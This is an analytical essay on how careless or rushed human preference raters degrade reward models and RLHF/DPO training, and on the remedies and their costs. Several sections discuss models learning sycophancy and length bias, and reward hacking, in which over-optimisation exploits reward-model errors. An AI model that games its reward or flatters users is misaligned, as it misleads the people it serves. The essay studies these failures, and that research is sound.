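Published estimates of the error rate in real preference data are high. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences on one chatbot benchmark were wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the rate at 39% for Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, while Im and Li cite estimates of more than 25% for the same data. This gap suggests the figure depends heavily on how researchers define an error.

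Many of these "errors" may be honest differences in taste. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, even careful raters will disagree with the majority on 25% of pairs. Aouad and colleagues produced their noisy labels by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the gold model's scores. In the standard theory, careful people choose this way, yet a third of the labels favored the lower-scoring response.

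On pairs that divide people 75 to 25, carelessness at η = 0.8 raises the error rate from 25% to 30%. The results of Gao, Alon and Metzler suggest that this would lower the win rate by less than five points. If the dataset consisted of closer pairs that divide people 60 to 40, the same carelessness would raise the error rate only from 40% to 42%. But the win rate falls much faster at those error rates, so the two-point increase could lower it by four to six points. Carelessness may therefore matter most on close pairs, where it is also hardest to detect.

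### Must labels match to train similar models?

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple (*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, 2024) used real human labels to train an animated walking figure instead of a chatbot. Fifty people watched each pair of videos and voted for the better example of standing, walking or running, and the majority decided the label. The researchers also labelled the pairs with a hand-written formula for good movement, and trained one figure on each set of labels.

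In the first round, the human labels for running matched the formula's labels on only 58% of pairs, yet the figures trained on each set did about equally well. The figure trained on human labels scored 1.01 and the one trained on the formula's labels scored 0.96, where 1 is the performance of a figure trained on the formula itself. For walking, the labels matched on 75% of pairs, and the human labels produced the better figure, by 0.87 to 0.69. The low match rate does not mean that people were often wrong, because voters could call a pair a tie, while the formula always picked a winner, so every tie counted as a mismatch. Metcalf and colleagues think the ties may even have helped, because they showed which differences were unimportant.

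The human labels were less useful later, when the figures had improved and the differences between videos were smaller. After the last of ten rounds, the standing figure scored 0.61 with human labels and 0.96 with labels from the formula. By then, agreement among voters, corrected for chance, had risen from about 0.1 to 0.45. Choosing training pairs by agreement did not help in a separate test, where the walking figure scored 0.56 with the 100 pairs that had the most agreement and 0.87 with 100 random pairs.

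These results support the earlier warning that agreement can be a poor guide to the value of labels, but they are weaker evidence about carelessness, because a majority vote among 50 people hides much of it. On pairs that divide people 75 to 25, the majority would still choose the usual answer more than 99% of the time if each voter guessed on a fifth of the pairs. Preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so a careless choice goes uncorrected. The scoring also favoured the formula, because the same formula produced one set of labels and scored the results.

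### How a small bias grows

If errors favour one kind of answer, training can enlarge them. In the earlier example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, strain affects a fifth of the labels and raises the share of all labels favouring the validating answer by three percentage points. A pair that would have split evenly then splits 53 to 47 in favour of the validating answer, and that answer's score rises by ln(53/47) = 0.12.

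How much this gain changes the trained model depends on the penalty weight β. The table assumes the starting model was equally likely to write either answer.

| β | Odds of the validating answer multiply by | Share of validating answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

With β = 1, the model would write the validating answer as often as raters chose it, but with β = 0.1, a three-point shift in the labels becomes a 27-point shift in the answers. These values are illustrative and describe the ideal end point of training, which real training does not reach. The effect of a β of 0.1 also depends on the scale of the scores.

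Under the same assumptions, shortcuts could do more damage than strain. Suppose raters pick the longer answer on a fifth of pairs without reading, and judge the rest with care. An evenly matched pair would then split 60 to 40 in favour of the longer answer, raising its score by 0.41. With β = 0.1, the model would write the longer answer 98% of the time. If the raters had instead clicked at random on that fifth of pairs, the split would have stayed even.

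The shortcut can also reverse the order of the scores. A longer answer that only 40% of people prefer would win 52% of the labels, because 0.8 × 40% + 20% = 52%. Any longer answer that more than 37.5% of people prefer would win most of the labels. The model might then learn to give the nervous speaker a page of tips when two tips would be enough.

The developer may not notice the problem if the same hurried raters also judge the finished model. Suppose its answers are always longer than the old model's but no better. The raters would choose the longer answers 60% of the time, and the developer would conclude that training had worked. A fair test needs judges who have enough time to read the answers.

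### Length and agreement with the user

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models with less capacity, or less freedom to move from the starting model, relied more on simple features such as response length. Correcting for length during training did not stop quality from eventually falling, and may have made the decline worse. This suggests that length was not the only feature contributing to the decline.

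*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested label errors whose probability depended on features of the answers, including length, instead of being the same for every pair. As the share of flipped labels rose, DPO and SimPO, two common methods of training directly on preferences, quickly became worse at telling the preferred answer from the rejected one. The researchers added these errors artificially, so the results do not show whether hurried raters choose longer answers more often than rested ones.

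A model can also learn to agree with its users, which researchers call sycophancy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that Sharma and colleagues found, in existing preference data, that people were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. If the nervous speaker says the best plan is to stay up all night memorising every word, one answer might praise the plan and another might explain why sleep would help more. A rater can see at a glance that the first answer agrees with the user, but may need longer to decide whether the advice is sound.

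Shapira and colleagues (whose analysis Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also describe) worked out that, to a first approximation, training makes a model more agreeable if the starting model's agreeing answers score higher on average than its other answers. This may happen even if raters don't value agreement itself, for example if they reward warmth and agreeing answers tend to be warmer.

This research does not show that poor working conditions cause sycophancy, because well-paid raters with plenty of time may also prefer answers that agree with the user. To test the effect of time pressure, a developer could include pairs of answers to a user who is mistaken, give a random half of the raters a short time limit, and check whether that half chooses the answer that agrees with the user more often.

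### Why 1,000 raters may count as 48

Hiring more raters does not remove a bias they share. It may not even make the labels much more precise. People who work for the same vendor read the same guidelines, keep similar hours and face the same time limits, so their errors may resemble one another. Survey researchers adjust for such similarity by working out how many independent people a group is worth. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply their formula to raters who each supply one label:

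effective number = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

N is the total number of raters, n is the number in each group, and the correlation ρ is the share of variation in labels that comes from differences between groups. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with ρ = 0.1, the effective number of raters is 1,000 / 20.9, or about 48.

Adding people to the same five groups would barely raise the effective number of raters. With 10,000 raters in groups of 2,000, it rises only to 50. Dividing the original 1,000 raters into 50 groups of 20 would raise it to about 345, provided the groups worked under different conditions. Fifty teams with the same manager and time limit might behave like one large group.

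The correlation does not change the average bias, but it makes the bias harder to detect. On an evenly divided question, the result from 1,000 independent raters would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points by chance. With an effective number of 48, it would be off by 7.2 points, so a three-point bias could easily be mistaken for chance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured ρ among preference raters, and the effective number depends heavily on it. At ρ = 0.01, the same 1,000 people would count as about 334 independent raters.

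### Training too hard on an imperfect reward model

Even error-free labels leave a reward model with mistakes, because it learns from only a limited number of pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined what happens when training exploits those mistakes. OpenAI's six-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model served as the gold model, meaning that its preferences counted as correct, and labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against each one.

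At first, both the smaller reward model and the gold model gave the new answers higher scores. Later, the gold model's scores began to fall while the smaller model's scores kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, in which the model being trained first learns to give better answers and then learns only how to raise the smaller model's scores.

One of the optimisation methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed the curve

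d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b. If worse labels raised b by a quarter, the peak would come a fifth sooner and be a fifth lower. This is only an example, since the main experiments did not include labelling errors.

In experiments that varied the number of labels, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more labels produced higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Training on the same labels four times brought no improvement, whereas collecting four times as many did. A developer with poor labels therefore can't expect to compensate by training the reward model on them for longer.

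Random mistakes in the scores do not, by themselves, have to make the answers worse. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, both follow a bell curve, and the errors vary a quarter as much as true quality (measured by variance). An answer that scores three points above average will then be better than average by

3 × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 2.4 points.

The reward model's scores overstate quality, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that this kind of error can't explain why quality eventually falls. Some other pattern must cause the decline, such as occasional huge errors or a feature like length that stops being a sign of quality in extreme cases. Raters who use shortcuts could introduce such a feature.

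More recently, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer is often one the reward model overrates, and the risk grows with the number of answers it chooses from. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. If a reward model is wrong about quality throughout, the developer does best to use the starting model unchanged.

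*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) includes a test with human judges, who preferred a model after 79 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning to the starting model. By 158 steps its performance had dropped sharply, although its reward score was still rising. The gold model's scores in this research therefore seem to reflect something people notice too. In a separate experiment, making 15% of the reward model's labels wrong lowered the gold score for every training method tested.

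Models trained directly on preferences have the same problem. In the 2024 study of direct methods, which used GPT-4 as the judge, the results fitted a curve similar to the one from OpenAI's experiments. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, collecting new human labels and retraining the reward model can slow the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain. New labels from the same hurried raters may correct some of the reward model's mistakes but repeat the raters' own.

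### The missing experiment

Researchers usually imitate poor human labels by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs, chosen at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) still calls this a standard protocol. Tired raters' errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. They may be more common late in a shift or on long answers, and a few raters may make most of them. Experiments with flipped labels show how a model responds to a given error rate, but not what error rate a ten-hour shift produces or which answers tired raters wrongly prefer.

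Developers can't easily trace a finished model's flaws back to its raters. Liu and colleagues describe a model's performance as a delayed and noisy guide to any one rater's effort, because training combines labels from many people. If a new model is too wordy, the cause could be rushed raters, a change in the guidelines or the training method.

A direct test would have to train models on labels from different working conditions. A developer could run the trial of short and long time limits suggested earlier and train one model on each group's labels. To test whether the direction of the errors matters, the developer could train a third model on the unhurried group's labels, after flipping some at random until they matched an independent set of careful labels only as often as the hurried group's did.

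Fresh judges with plenty of time would then compare the three models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. If the model trained on hurried labels did worse than the one trained on random flips, earlier experiments would have underestimated the harm from rushing. If the two did equally well, those experiments would be a reasonable guide to that harm. About 780 comparisons would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. The developer should train each model several times, because runs on identical labels can produce slightly different models.

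## When is it worth improving raters' conditions rather than correcting or replacing their labels?

A developer with careless raters and a fixed budget has four main options. It can pay for better conditions, buy more labels for each pair, correct or filter the labels, or have a model make most of the labels and hire fewer people. Nobody seems to have compared all four at the same cost. A simple calculation can still show how much a careful label would be worth if better conditions produced one.

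### A break-even price for care

Suppose careful raters split 75 to 25 on a pair, and the developer takes a majority vote to find out which answer most people prefer. For a given level of certainty, the number of labels it needs is roughly proportional to

p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²,

where p is the share of labels favouring the more popular answer. The top line is the variance of a single label, and the bottom line is the square of the lead that the vote has to detect. For careful raters, p is 0.75 and the formula gives 3. For raters at η = 0.8, p is 0.70 and it gives 5.25, so the developer needs 1.75 times as many labels. If better conditions restored full care, it could pay up to 75% more per label without losing money. At 50 cents a label, the break-even price is 87.5 cents.

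Exact vote counts give a slightly lower break-even price of about 83 cents. Nine careful labels produce the right majority about 95% of the time, and raters at η = 0.8 need 15 labels to do as well.

The answer depends heavily on how careless the raters were and how much they improve:

| Pairs judged with care, before | After | Most the developer could add to the price of a label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 237% |
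| 80% | 100% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% | 33% |
| 95% | 100% | 14% |

The table assumes a fixed fee per label. Hourly pay leaves less room for a raise, because careful raters take longer. If a careful judgement takes two minutes and a guess takes ten seconds, a rater at η = 0.8 averages 98 seconds a label. A fully careful rater takes 120 seconds, so each label costs 22% more at the same hourly pay. The developer could then raise pay from $15 an hour to about $21, but not to $25.

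Cheaper changes don't need to improve labels as much to be worthwhile. For example, a paid ten-minute break in every hour adds 20% to the cost of a label, and would be worth it if it raised the share of pairs that raters judge carefully from 80% to about 86%.

All of this assumes that raters' conditions affect how carefully they work. The pay experiments found modest gains at best, and a raise that leaves η at 0.8 does not improve the labels. The calculation also assumes that several people label each pair, but many preference datasets have one label per pair, and developers spend extra money on labeling new pairs. In that case, 100 labels at η = 0.8 on evenly matched pairs are as useful as about 64 careful ones, so the developer could pay at most 56% more per label.

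### What extra labels cannot fix

Extra labels are the simplest fix for random guessing, but they make the errors from a shared shortcut worse. In the earlier example, raters who sometimes picked the longer answer gave 52% of their labels to an answer that only 40% of people preferred. That answer wins a majority vote about 55% of the time with nine labels and about 90% of the time with 1,001. Longer time limits could be worth far more than the 75% in the break-even case if they stopped raters from taking the shortcut, because no number of hurried labels would give the same result.

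*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that more data is unlikely to resolve noise in human preferences, including changes in one annotator's judgement over time. That seems too pessimistic about changes with no consistent direction, which average out. More data is unlikely to help when a whole workforce judges differently late in a shift, but shorter shifts might prevent the problem.

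A developer can also put more rater effort into each comparison. Where human labels are scarce, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends having raters pick the best of a larger set of answers, so that each comparison teaches the model more. Where models supply cheap labels, it recommends smaller sets and more comparisons. The paper calls the extra work modest and says that a knockout tournament needs at most log₂ N comparisons to find the best of N answers, but log₂ N is the number of rounds. Finding the best of eight takes three rounds and seven comparisons, which adds a lot of reading for raters who are already skimming.

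### Training methods that allow for errors

A developer can change how it trains on its existing labels instead of buying better ones. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses two methods for doing this. Both assume that every label has the same chance ε of being reversed, regardless of the pair or the rater. A commitment level of 0.8 corresponds to ε = 0.1.

Label smoothing, the older method, hedges each label:

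smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × (loss for the label as recorded) + ε × (loss for the label reversed).

When a pair of responses has only one label, ordinary training can keep widening the gap between their scores without limit. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 stops widening the gap once the model's odds in favor of the labeled choice reach nine to one, so a single bad label does less damage.

Robust direct preference optimisation subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

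robust loss = [(1 − ε) × (loss as recorded) − ε × (loss reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

The subtraction cancels, on average, what the flipped labels add to the loss. Here is what each method would learn, with plenty of labels, about a pair on which careful people split 75 to 25:

| Labels and training method | Split the model learns | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Careful labels, ordinary training | 75 to 25 | 1.10 |
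| η = 0.8, ordinary training | 70 to 30 | 0.85 |
| η = 0.8, smoothing with ε = 0.1 | 66 to 34 | 0.66 |
| η = 0.8, robust loss with ε = 0.1 | 75 to 25 | 1.10 |
| η = 0.8, robust loss with ε = 0.25 | 90 to 10 | 2.20 |

Carelessness already makes the gap too small, and smoothing shrinks it further. The robust loss restores the gap, but only if the developer knows ε. If the developer treats the quarter of careful labels that differ from the majority as errors, training turns an ordinary difference in taste into near-unanimity (last row). In practice, developers have to tune ε by testing several values.

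Even with the right ε, the robust loss does not recover the lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the model's error that is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. At ε = 0.1 the first factor is 1.25, so the developer needs 1.25², or about 1.56, times as many labels to reach the same bound as with error-free labels. This 56% increase matches the figure in the break-even calculation for pairs with one label each.

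A bias that all raters share breaks the assumption behind both methods. If the shortcut turns an even split into 60 to 40 in favour of the longer answer, training with the robust loss at ε = 0.1 produces a split of 62.5 to 37.5. The correction increases the bias because it assumes that random errors have hidden part of a real preference.

Newer methods try to identify wrong labels. Ordinary direct training gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model's current ranking. *ROPO* (2024) points out that this can amplify mistakes and proposes weighting such labels more cautiously. But this would also reduce the influence of careful raters whose unusual preferences contradict the model's ranking.

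Tests with artificial errors show that these methods reduce the harm from wrong labels but don't eliminate it. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested them with up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset flipped at random. Smoothing and the robust loss slowed the decline in performance, but it was still noticeable at the higher error rates. The paper's own method, which limits the influence of labels that conflict with the model's current ranking, performed best at every rate but also got worse as errors increased.

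*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) simulates both random errors and errors that depend on features of the answers. Its method had a slightly lower estimation error than the robust loss on both kinds. In one setting, the method corrected between 27% and 85% of the flipped labels, and the share was highest where the errors were most clear-cut. Close pairs, where careless labels are hardest to spot, therefore benefit least. The researchers also tuned every method on clean validation data, which a developer could get only from careful raters.

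Switching from a Bradley-Terry reward model to an ordinary classifier may also be a cheap partial remedy for poor labels. In simulations with 40,000 labels, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but classifiers held up better when the labels were poorer.

### Filtering and the minority

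Filtering removes suspect labels before training. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. The most successful method scored both answers in each pair with six public reward models and removed the pair if more than half of the models gave a higher score to the answer labeled as worse. Yeh and Li then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the remaining pairs and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

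The average score rose on all four datasets, from 6.0 to 7.3 on Anthropic's data and from 6.3 to 8.5 on a safety dataset. Reversing the suspect labels instead of removing them cut the average score on the safety dataset to 3.2. However, the test favoured this kind of filter, because reward models both chose the data and scored the results, and these models may share biases that people do not have. The evidence on how much to remove is mixed. Yeh and Li put the best removal rate at 20% to 30%, but on one dataset a different filter lowered the average score at every rate from 10% to 40%.

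The improvement may have little to do with careless raters. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the vote had marked as unreliable and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to write product descriptions without any product data. Some of the labels were correct, which helps explain why reversing them did harm. Even a well-rested rater can't make a useful choice between two made-up product descriptions. Improving the prompts would fix that problem more cheaply than raising pay.

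Harvey and colleagues similarly separate error from ambiguity, subjectivity, impossible tasks and the effects of who the annotator is, and argue that each needs a different remedy. Filtering labels by agreement treats all of them as error.

Filtering out labels that disagree with the majority can remove carefully considered minority views. Suppose 100 raters at η = 0.8 label the nervous speaker's pair, on which people split 75 to 25. On average, 70 labels favour the warm answer and 30 the blunt one. Of those 30, 20 come from people who read both answers and preferred the blunt one, and ten are guesses. The filter removes all 30 but keeps the ten guesses that happened to favour the warm answer, so a model trained on the remaining labels would learn that everyone wants the warm answer.

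Yeh and Li acknowledge that without correct answers they could not count how many good labels their filters removed. A developer could reduce the risk of losing good labels by repeating some pairs and removing raters who answer them inconsistently, since someone with unusual but stable taste will pass. This would not catch raters who take consistent shortcuts, and it could still change what the data favours, as the 18.6% of harm verdicts that flipped suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

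### Labels made by models

A model does not get tired, and having several copies judge the same pair costs very little, but its judgments can be consistent and still wrong. The order of the two answers can affect its choice, so researchers usually randomise it. Filtering with a single judge, GPT-4o, lowered the average score on one of Yeh and Li's datasets from 6.5 to 5.7. Current models are much stronger and might do better.

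In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a mixture of human and AI labels on image generators. They started with 5,000 human-labelled pairs of images, kept a quarter of the labels, and replaced the rest with labels from Qwen, an open model. On a held-out sample, Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, while CLIP, an older image model, agreed on only about 50%.

The 80% figure probably reflects an easy set of pairs. On pairs that divide people 75 to 25, even a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match only 75% of people's choices. The researchers used a filtered, high-quality dataset, so Qwen may do much worse on close choices.

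Adding uncorrected AI labels did not reliably help. One generator scored 21.76 on an automatic measure of human preference with only the 1,250 human labels, and 21.71 when the researchers added 3,750 labels from Qwen. With their correction, it scored 21.91, about the same as the 21.88 it reached with all 5,000 human labels. The differences are small and come from automatic scoring, so they are only moderate evidence that a quarter of the human labels is enough.

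The correction works by comparing the two kinds of label on the pairs that have both:

total loss = (average loss with AI labels on all pairs) + (average loss with human labels − average loss with AI labels, on the human-labelled pairs).

Suppose the AI picks the longer answer 65% of the time and people pick it 50% of the time. The correction measures this 15-point difference on the human-labelled pairs and subtracts it from the AI's rate on all pairs, leaving 50%. But if the human raters were in a hurry and picked the longer answer 60% of the time, the correction would subtract only five points and leave 60%. The labels for thousands of pairs that no person had seen would then reflect the hurried raters' bias toward longer answers.

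This makes better conditions cheaper relative to their benefit. In Pham and colleagues' mixture, each human correction counts four times, once for its own pair and once for each of three pairs without a human label. At 50 cents each, 5,000 human labels cost $2,500, while 1,250 labels at the full break-even price of 87.5 cents cost about $1,100. A developer could therefore cut its labelling bill by more than half and still pay raters 75% more per label, though far fewer people would have work.

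Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human labels in a similar way on a much larger scale. People checked a small set of pairs under strict rules, and a group of language models labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled ones as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The researchers then extended the process automatically and trained on 26 million pairs. Their best reward model beat all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks, and their tests confirmed that the human labels mattered.

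One wrong human label could lead to several wrong machine labels in such a system. Whenever the reward model's prediction differed from a human label, the researchers retrieved up to eight similar pairs for the language models to label, and those models could be given the human label as an example. Skywork's raters could also use search engines and AI assistants, as long as they made the final decision, so even the human labels may partly reflect a model's output.

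Having a model suggest each label for a person to approve may not save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 online workers who tagged quotations from community discussions by theme. Workers averaged 54 seconds a quotation without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though part of the increase may be due to an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

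The workers often adopted the suggested tags, which significantly changed the mix of labels. They also felt more confident. When Schroeder and colleagues used the resulting labels to grade the language models, the models appeared more accurate. Tagging themes differs from choosing between two answers, but a preference rater who sees a model's choice first may well follow it. The developer would then pay for human labels that no longer provide an independent check on the model.

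### A trial at equal cost

A fair comparison of the four options requires one experiment that uses the same pairs and spends the same amount on each option. A developer could recruit 80 people willing to work for $15 an hour and, once they have accepted, randomly assign each to $15 or $25. It could separately assign each person to two-hour or eight-hour sessions. To study tenure, it could have a random half start two months before the others, then give everyone the same pairs in the same weeks. It should also keep the last labels of any early starters who leave.

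In the comparison period, each rater would label 1,000 pairs and label 50 of them again. Every rater counts towards all three comparisons, so each comparison would have 2,000 repeats on each side. Results from the same rater are likely to be similar. If their correlation is 0.05, the 2,000 repeats are equivalent to about 580 independent ones, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in η from 1 to 0.9 when δ = 0.1.

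The developer would then train a reward model for each option. At two minutes a label, $20,000 buys 40,000 labels at $15 an hour or 24,000 at $25. One model could train on the 24,000 better-paid labels and another on the 40,000 cheaper ones. A third could train on the cheaper labels after filtering or with a robust loss, and a fourth on a smaller set of human labels plus as many AI labels as the remaining money buys. Separate judges with plenty of time would label the test pairs, including many in which the longer answer is worse.

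Most existing datasets cannot support this kind of analysis. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used ones lack repeated items and information about timing. For each label, a developer would need to keep:

- a pseudonym for the rater, the rater's start date and, if the rater left, the date and reason;
- the pay rate, payment rule and time limit in force;
- the time of the label, the time spent on it, and the time since the session began and since the last break;
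- the version of the guidelines, the position of each answer on the screen, and whether the pair was a repeat or a gold question;
- the rater's recent tasks, including any distressing material;
- any AI suggestion or tool the rater used;
- the original choice, even if a filter later removed or reversed it.

Vendors already hold much of this information for payroll and monitoring, but it is of little use to the developer unless the contract requires vendors to send it with the labels. None of it requires screen recordings or raters' real names.

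Developers and vendors owe raters fair pay and reasonable protection because raters are people doing a job, whether or not the reward model improves. If a trial found that better pay and shorter sessions made no difference to the labels, that would weaken the commercial case for these changes, but raters would still need to pay rent during unpaid waiting time, and graphic material would still distress them.
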